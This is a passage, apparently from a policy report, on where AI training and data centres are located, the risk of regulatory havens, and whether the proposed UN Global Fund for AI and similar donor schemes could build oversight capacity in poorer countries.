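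They then ran an event study, comparing the number of data centres that opened each year before and after a country adopted such a law, with countries without one as the control group. On average, a country gained 0.68 more data centres a year after tightening its law, about 21 percent above its earlier rate. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.97, so the data are consistent with anything from about 1.2 fewer data centres a year to about 2.6 more.

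The result is clearer for countries whose industries sell mostly to consumers and so handle more personal data. They gained about 1.3 sites a year, a rise of a third. Richer countries gained about one a year, though this could more easily be due to chance, and poorer countries gained almost nothing. Cryptocurrency mining centres, which do not process personal data, showed no change, so a general boom or a government's industrial policy is less likely to explain the gains.

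A law can bring in data centres even if it makes computing more expensive. Suppose computing costs $1.00 an hour abroad and $1.20 at home, and a new law raises the share of computing that companies must do at home from 30 to 40 percent. Their average price rises from $1.06 to $1.08 an hour. If they cut their use by 2 percent for every 1 percent rise in price, they buy about 4 percent less computing in total but 28 percent more at home.

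These results warrant caution. An earlier version of the paper, which Kässi and Lehdonvirta released in January, reported a much firmer result for richer countries and placed the United States at level 3, whereas the April version puts it at level 0. The data count sites without measuring their size, and probably miss many small or state-owned ones.

The study gives little support to the fear that strict digital rules drive data centres away, but its findings apply more to serving customers than to training. A law on personal data gives companies a reason to keep customer records in a country. It gives them much less reason to train models there, as the Chinese companies in Malaysia showed by carrying their data abroad. A safety rule for training would give developers no comparable reason to stay, so a government would have to offer one, such as cheap chips.

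### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Paying for a data centre does not guarantee control over it, because the operator may be foreign. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines who operates data centres outside the United States. Nationality is one basis on which a state can claim legal authority, so an American operator gives the US government a possible claim over a data centre in Europe or Africa.

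In the second and third quarters of 2024, the researchers asked an AI search tool whether each of 193 countries had any national computing projects, and searched by hand when the tool found nothing clear. They read the news articles, government announcements and industry reports themselves and recorded 26 facts about each project. They found 775 existing or planned projects, worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries. Because few owners publish their number of chips, the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

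| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% |
| Foreign, neither American nor Chinese | 12% | close to 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for almost half of the investment, because they run the most expensive ones. Among projects described as being for AI, their share of investment is 56 percent. Counting data centres inside the United States as well, Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government could claim authority over about 76 percent of the world's computing power.

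These figures are uncertain because a large group of projects has no identified operator. American companies' share of the investment is 48 percent if they run none of those projects and 84 percent if they run all of them. Among projects with a known operator, their share is about 75 percent.

Information on China is limited. Some governments deliberately publish little about their supercomputers, and the list attributes only 5 percent of investment to Chinese operators, including what they run inside China. China's true share is surely higher, so the 76 percent is probably too high. The list also stops in the third quarter of 2024, before the EU launched its gigafactory plan and much of the recent construction in the Gulf took place.

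Richardson and colleagues conclude that building at home does not guarantee control. The gigafactory rules address this by requiring each consortium to have a coordinator that Europeans control, use staff in the EU to run the core systems, and keep operating data there. But cloud companies that resell part of a site are exempt from many of these conditions. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips will also remain American. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain them.

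Foreign control of data centres is less of a problem for preventing havens than for national independence. If Microsoft runs a data centre in a country with no AI regulator, American officials may still be able to demand records or cut off a customer, whereas a locally owned site there might have no oversight. But these powers work only if the company cooperates and the host government does not block them.

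### India

India also subsidises computing time, and it already had state supercomputers such as AIRAWAT. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2020 government policy that stresses keeping data centres in the country to protect national interests. They also list India among the countries with investments of more than $10 billion for which they could identify no American or Chinese operator. If Indian companies run those sites, Indian authorities have more control over them than many European governments have over data centres in their own countries.

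Slow construction is a larger obstacle than cost. Colt, an American company, took six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a 100-megawatt data centre there. Carnegie's model ranks India fifth of the ten countries, partly because its construction and labour costs are low. India would rise to second if it could build a year faster, so quicker grid connections might keep more training in the country than a subsidy would.

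Unlike faster construction, a subsidy gives officials a contract with the developer, which they could use to ask for the reports that Abungu and colleagues proposed. India's personal data law gives them little help. Kässi and Lehdonvirta class it as one of the more permissive, allowing companies to send data abroad and holding them liable if someone misuses it. A developer unwilling to accept the conditions could turn down the subsidy and rent chips in another country.

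### Can public money keep developers at home?

State spending is far smaller than that of the largest companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on AI data centres in 2026. The EU's €30 billion, most of it private and spread over several years, is about 5 percent of that. The seven gigafactories must together have the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s at full size, fewer than the estimated million that Chinese companies rent abroad.

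Europe is also starting late. In June 2025, the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in hosting a gigafactory, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took delivery of its first chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips of a newer and much faster type, and the Commission had not yet opened the bidding.

A gigafactory smaller than Abilene could still be useful to a European start-up or university. Its customers could train models that the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not need Europe's subsidies, so they would not accept safety conditions to get them.

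Whether a subsidy keeps a developer at home also depends on why it would leave. More chips at home would have removed most of the Chinese companies' reason to rent them in Malaysia and Indonesia. A subsidy doesn't remove a developer's reason to leave if it wants to escape a safety rule, because the rule still applies to the subsidised chips.

In that case the subsidy has to outweigh the cost of the rule. The hypothetical company described earlier would move its training abroad once a rule cost it more than $200 million a year. Public purchases at a large gigafactory come to about €80 million ($90 million) a year in the first phase. Even if governments gave the company all of that computing time for free, it would still move its training abroad once the rule cost more than about $290 million a year. A ban or a long delay could easily cost a large developer more than that.

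### More computing power, more places to train

Public money could even make the problem worse if a country builds data centres before it has anyone to oversee them. This risk is smaller in the EU because it already has the AI Office, though the office's powers do not cover every training run in the EU. The risk is greater in South Africa. Richardson and colleagues list it with India among the countries with large data-centre investments and no identified American or Chinese operator, and Schwab and colleagues found no provision there on general-purpose AI.

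An ordinary data centre can't train a frontier model, but if a government adds thousands of AI chips to one, a foreign developer could use it to train a large model without telling anyone. American export rules would offer some protection, since every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could find chip data used American-designed chips. However, the rules mainly target Chinese customers.

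A finance ministry could reduce this risk by releasing the money only with a regulator's approval. Before the first chips arrived, the data centre's operator would agree to check its customers, keep records of large training runs and admit inspectors. A country without inspectors would have to spend part of the budget on hiring them. Salaries for a small team would cost little compared with a data centre worth billions, but the government would have to keep paying them after the building was finished.

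## The proposed Global Fund for AI and help for regulators in poorer countries

Many governments cannot afford a large data centre or the staff to inspect one. In July 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a Global Fund for AI to help the poorest of them build basic capacity. He set out the details in a report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

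The idea for the fund came from an expert body that advised Guterres in 2024 and wanted "to put a floor under the AI divide". The Assembly had asked him only to suggest voluntary ways to fund such work, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. In November 2026 he told reporters that the Assembly itself had proposed the fund, but Verum Signal's fact-check *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026) found that he had proposed it to the Assembly. The difference matters because the governments asked for options and have not promised to pay for any of them.

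### Five tiers of AI maturity

Guterres sorts countries into five tiers, which differ in what they need and in who is likely to pay for it:

| Tier | Typical country | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, few specialists, usually no AI strategy | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or government, pilot projects, patchy rules | Domestic revenue, aid, philanthropy |
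| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-sized computing clusters, stronger universities, first start-ups | Development banks, philanthropy, public-private partnerships |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI, stable power, skilled workforce | Development banks, philanthropy, public-private partnerships |
| 4, "AI developers" | Companies that build large general-purpose models | Private investors and lenders |

The tiers reflect computing power, data, skilled workers, international collaboration, national strategy and the size of the digital economy. The tier descriptions mention governance, but oversight capacity is not a criterion, so the United States would belong in tier 4 despite having no federal law on frontier AI.

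The fund would concentrate on tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1. Its goal is a "minimum irreducible capacity" of basic skills, compute, data and models, a national AI strategy, and some part in international cooperation. Guterres expects this minimum to be of similar size in most countries at first. Many are far from it. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

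To reach tier 1, a country would also set up a national AI centre to manage shared machines, train people and take part in talks on international standards. The centre could house the government's AI expertise, but the plan does not give it inspectors or the power to punish anyone.

### Where the money would come from

Governments and philanthropists would provide most of the money voluntarily. Guterres also suggests that big technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of their transactions. At those rates, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion to $30 trillion of transactions. He modeled the idea on an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or less than $150 million a year, for Unitaid, a global health agency. Passengers have to pay that charge, whereas companies could stop donating at any time.

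Another option is to borrow against future aid. Donor governments would sign binding promises to pay over many years, the World Bank or a similar body would sell bonds backed by those promises, and the fund would receive the proceeds up front. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, nearly doubled its funding this way in the first five years. The bonds make money available sooner, but donors still pay the full amount plus interest.

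Creditors could also cancel debt in return for spending on AI. For example, a lender could write off $50 million if the government that owed it spent the same amount on AI infrastructure and training at home. This would suit countries whose debt payments leave little for anything new, but a government already in default would have to find the money elsewhere, since it has already stopped making payments.

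The fund could release its grants in instalments as countries reached agreed targets. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, works this way. For AI, the choice of targets would determine whether the grants improved a country's oversight or only gave it more computers.

### Three billion dollars and no named donors

The 2025 plan called for an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, enough to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. In February 2026 Guterres set the target at $3 billion, telling a summit in New Delhi that this was "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In July he said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, as The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief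 António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported.

The fund was still a proposal when he spoke in Barbados on 23 November. The closing declaration of the summit there sought about $3 billion in initial pledges but contained no firm commitments and named no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. It therefore appears that no money has been publicly pledged. The next Secretary-General will have to decide whether to keep seeking pledges.

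If the fund raised $3 billion and split it equally among 100 countries, slightly more than the 92 that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get $30 million. That is $7.5 million to $15 million a year over two to four years. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly £66 million (about $88 million) a year, six to twelve times as much. But the American institute began in 2024 with about $10 million, so $30 million could pay for a modest oversight body if the country spent it on nothing else.

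The country's share would also have to pay for computers, data and training, which the fund is meant to cover. A team of 20 inspectors and testers at $60,000 each, a hypothetical but generous figure for a poor country, would cost $1.2 million a year, or $4.8 million over four years. That is about a sixth of the country's share. A government could therefore pay for both computers and inspectors, but the plan reserves no money for inspectors.

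The chips would probably be too few to create a new haven for training. $10 million would buy about 230 chips at the per-chip price of the Indonesian cluster that INF Tech rented. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would need about 18 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and 15 years to reach 10²⁶.

Participants in the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of graphics chips shared by several countries, Xinhua reported. If ten countries each put in $10 million, they would own a cluster like INF Tech's, which could reach the EU's threshold in about eight weeks. The members would need to agree in advance who could book the whole cluster and which country's officials would check what that customer was training.

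### What other donors pay for

Poorer countries can already get money for AI from sources other than the proposed fund, but most of it is for specific purposes. The table draws on 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026) and *Financing the AI Triad* by Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026).

| Initiative | Amount | Purpose |
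|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation, September 2026 | $1 billion over two years | Education ($400 million), health ($400 million), farming ($100 million), data in neglected languages ($100 million) |
| United Arab Emirates, November 2025 | $1 billion | AI projects in Africa, with openings for Emirati companies |
| Current AI, 2025 | $400 million to start | Public datasets and open-source tools |
| Africa AI Fund, proposed in April 2025 | $60 billion | Research, start-ups, infrastructure and governance |

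The Gates Foundation's four headings include no separate amount for regulators. The Emirati scheme has drawn inquiries worth more than its whole budget, and officials say they are deploying just over a tenth of that budget. The scheme is represented by an export-finance office, which can lend to governments that buy Emirati products. The African fund is the only one of the four initiatives with governance among its stated purposes, and it is also the least certain. Guterres noted in 2025 that several large announcements did not identify where the money would come from.

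The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have a scheme called AI 10 Billion. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in October that the scheme would begin in five countries.

### What the UN plan offers regulators

Most of the plan is about building capacity. Two passages cover help for regulators. One recommends training officials to write AI policy and understand its effects on human rights, and the other argues that basic technical skills would equip "legislators, regulators and officials" to write effective laws. The plan has no budget line for enforcement, no target for the number of inspectors, and no provision for testing dangerous capabilities.

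The plan also describes a German programme that teaches officials to assess AI systems and write procurement rules. It credits the course with helping more than 87 percent of graduates implement national AI strategies within 18 months. One official cannot implement a national strategy alone, so several graduates may be counting the same one, and writing a strategy is much easier than carrying out an inspection.

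The fund's stated aims do not include preventing regulatory havens. Guterres wants to stop poorer countries from being only consumers of AI or suppliers of resources for it. But in Barbados he warned of a race to the bottom on safety standards, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He also presented the fund there as a way to narrow the gap between countries' abilities to manage AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That is closer to oversight than the list he gave in New Delhi of skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". He has not said how much of the fund's money would go to oversight.

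Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, cited World Bank figures showing 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. These teams handle events such as cyberattacks, so their number is a reasonable proxy for a country's ability to notice that somebody is misusing AI against it, though it doesn't show how large or skilled the teams are.

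### Lessons from nine other funds

Velasco and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asked how donors should organise funding for AI in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The senior researcher was Robert Trager, who also led the proposal to certify countries. They reviewed funding in health, climate, infrastructure and technology, and compared nine funds, including Gavi, the AIDS fund, the Green Climate Fund and the UN Technology Bank. They chose funds with very different purposes because they thought a feature common to all of them might also work for AI.

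From this comparison they drew five design principles:

- **Governance.** Independent experts review proposals, and no contributor holds more than 20 percent of the votes.
- **Predictable finance.** Donors replenish the fund every three to five years, and it keeps reserves for 12 months of payments.
- **Measured outcomes.** A few clear indicators show progress, and the fund revises them as it learns.
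- **Local ownership.** Each country writes its own investment case, and outside money speeds up what the country has already decided to do.
- **Integrity.** The fund reports its finances in real time, orders random forensic audits and protects whistleblowers.

A country would submit its case, a board and independent experts would review it, and the fund would pay for about 12 months of work. Further money would depend on the results. The limit on votes means that the fund would need at least five contributors of similar weight, but it has not yet named any.

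Velasco and colleagues found no published research that "systematically examines which financing approaches succeed or fail" in building AI capacity in low-income countries, and they call their principles hypotheses. AI became a development priority only after about 2018, so there has been little time to observe results. Their comparison also can't separate the effects of individual features, since a fund with independent reviewers may also have richer donors or an easier task. Vaccines are a particularly favourable case because clinics can count the children they vaccinate.

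The five principles would apply to grants for inspectors as well as computers, but the paper does not develop that use. It organises financing around data, algorithms and compute, and treats skilled people and governance as essential conditions outside the framework, so a country could follow its advice and still have nobody to inspect a data centre.

### Can outside help make a regulator effective?

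More capacity could make havens rarer if it helped officials find and stop dangerous activity. A regulator with trained staff could ask a data-centre operator for its customer records, recognise a large unreported training run and order it to stop. A police unit with the same skills could identify the people behind an undressing app or an automated fraud.

The closest precedent with measured results is Tax Inspectors Without Borders, launched in 2015 by the UN Development Programme and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Multinational companies can shift profits to low-tax countries through the prices their subsidiaries charge one another, and many tax offices have no one who can challenge those prices. The programme sends experienced auditors to work on current cases beside local officials, who keep the legal authority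 and learn by doing the audit.

The organisers credit the programme with more than $2 billion in additional tax and estimate a return of about $100 per dollar of running costs. These figures rely on reports from the assisted tax offices, with no comparison to similar offices that received no help. Some of the money might have come in anyway, and a few large settlements can account for much of the total. Even if the true return were a tenth as high, the programme would still have raised about $10 per dollar of running costs.

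It shows that visiting experts can help a willing office act against powerful foreign companies within a few years. The officials had a law to enforce and a local subsidiary to audit, and the revenue from the audits gave them a reason to continue. AI inspectors would bring in no direct revenue, so a finance ministry would be more tempted to close the unit when the grant ended. Many countries also have no law for them to enforce.

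Tax auditors can also draw on decades of agreed methods. The UN's scientific panel on AI found in July 2026 that methods of evaluating AI were underdeveloped and that institutions for independent risk assessment "remain embryonic", according to *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* in The Indian Express. The methods a visiting AI tester teaches may be out of date within a year.

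The programme also helps the countries that lose tax to havens, but it does not change the havens, whose governments do not want to collect the tax. An AI equivalent would help countries investigate foreign fraud gangs and chatbot companies that harm their residents. This would be useful, but it would not persuade a government that shelters such businesses to close them. Officials who profit from crime can also warn the targets before a raid, as in Cambodia.

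Training may also fail if the specialists a government trains to test AI models leave for private companies. According to an Emirates Foundation white paper described in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026), institutions take a decade to build, while most grants last one to three years. Guterres wants his fund to pay out quickly and then close once it has met its goals. That may suit buying computers, but it is a poor fit for a regulator that has to pay salaries every year.

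His plan does include a UN-backed service that could support something like the tax programme. It would match countries with donated expertise, computing time and training. Companies and governments could lend testers through it at little cost to the fund. The lenders would have to exclude anyone employed by a company under inspection, a conflict of interest that would be common because the field has so few experts.

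Grants tied to results could reward enforcement directly, but a fund would have to count more than laws and strategies. The money-laundering grey list has encouraged some governments to adopt rules they hardly apply. As a harder test, a cooperating customer could start a large training run without reporting it, and the fund could check whether the regulator finds out.

### Can money reduce the pressure to attract investors?

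A government short of capital may offer investors lax rules because it has little else to attract them. Public money could give it another way to obtain computers, jobs and skills, so it could refuse an investor who demanded exemption from inspection.

The threat of losing a grant is unlikely to work by itself, because private investments can be much larger. Velasco and colleagues list Microsoft commitments of $300 million in South Africa and $1.7 billion in Indonesia, which are ten times and nearly 60 times a country's $30 million share of the fund. If an investor offered a poor country a $300 million data centre on condition that nobody inspected it, the threat of losing the grant would do little to stop the government from accepting.

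But such an offer may be rare. The Carnegie Endowment's figures on data centres suggest that investors care most about construction time and electricity, so a government that gives up inspections may get nothing in return. A fund could help by paying for advice on contracts, which costs little, and for faster permits and grid connections.

Some of the help could increase the pressure on regulators. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that spreading AI through private investment may reinforce poorer countries' dependence on the same few companies. The UN's own panel warned about that concentration. A ministry that relies on one company for computing time and training will hesitate to fine it. The same risk applies to loans that governments must spend on the lender's products, as with the Emirati scheme.

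His argument is strongest for countries that import everything from one supplier. The panel has since described cheaper ways to build AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that countries can adapt open-weight models with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. A government that did this would depend less on any one company, but anyone could remove the safeguards from the models it used.

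Rich countries such as the Emirates also compete for investment, and a fund for tier 0 countries would have no effect on them.

### Would a stake in AI make countries support common rules?

Countries that only buy AI from abroad have little influence over the rules and may see little reason to enforce them. According to allAfrica, Guterres said 111 of the countries at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI. If importing countries had their own developers, testing centres and experts, they could help write common rules and would lose something if those rules collapsed.

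The UN has begun building human capacity in AI without the fund. By November 2026, its network for cooperation on AI capacity had 27 centres in five regions, WAM reported, up from just over 20 that governments had nominated by July. The centres exchange knowledge but do not enforce anything.

A stake in AI can also lead a country to oppose regulation. The United States has the most at stake and resists binding rules. A country that gains its first successful AI company may protect it from inspectors. Building an industry therefore supports common rules only if membership brings benefits that the country would lose by breaking them.

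Access to markets could be that benefit. President Macron told the Barbados summit by video that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of entering markets. He counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among its signatories, more than the six countries and ten companies reported two weeks earlier. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted a similar condition on purchases, which would let her government cut off a supplier's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said.

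Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a frontier developer could refuse to sell there on those terms. Refusing a group of 50 countries that asked for the same terms would be much harder. Small states would gain most from acting together, and experts paid for by the fund could write a common contract for all of them. This would not need a treaty or the agreement of Washington and Beijing.

### African proposals and the objection to imported rules

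*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by Samuel Segun and other African researchers, proposed an African AI safety institute, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, public education about AI, and a yearly safety forum under the African Union. The researchers noted that no African country then had a dedicated AI safety institute, although several had computer emergency response teams. Kenya had joined the international network of AI safety institutes as a founding member in 2024.

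Testing in local languages would add coverage that institutes in London or Washington do not provide. The UN panel found that users can get past a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. A tester who speaks Yoruba could find a flaw that an English-speaking team would miss, and developers everywhere could use the result. The panel also concluded that computing power, models and training numbers "tell only part of the story", and that countries also need the capacity to evaluate and govern AI.

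A shared institute would spread the cost of scarce specialists. If 20 countries each contributed $1 million a year, their combined budget would be twice what the American institute had in its first year. As a continental body, the institute could report a dangerous model or an unregistered training run, but only a national government could seize equipment or arrest anyone. It would also need members to keep paying after the first donors left.

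Some African critics object to the rules that such bodies might enforce. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries should not merely receive standards "that they did not adequately participate in shaping", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Research ICT Africa's *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit* (2025) argues that ideas of what counts as an AI risk differ between continents, and that the many overlapping governance documents make it harder to act on any of them.

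The objection has practical force. Segun and colleagues prioritize dangers such as fake videos in elections, lost jobs, dependence on foreign companies and environmental damage from AI. A regulator with 20 staff that spent its first years copying European paperwork requirements for frontier developers, none of which operate in the country, would have no time for these dangers. Citizens might reasonably ask what it was for, and the government would have a good excuse to cut its budget.

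But the objection is weaker for dangers that cross borders. A model that helps someone attack a bank in Nairobi can also help them attack one in Lagos or Paris, and the victims need a response from the country where the attacker works. Governments could agree on a short list of common duties, such as registering very large computing clusters, reporting serious incidents and answering foreign requests for evidence, and set the rest of their rules themselves. Most poor countries have no large cluster, so registration would require almost nothing of them until they built one.

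Donors and recipients may still want to use the same funding differently. A donor worried about havens would pay for inspectors, cybercrime police and incident reporting, while a health ministry would rather have a tool that helps nurses. The Oxford principle of local ownership supports the ministry's choice. A donor that wants oversight could fund it separately, so that the country does not have to give up clinic software to hire an inspector.
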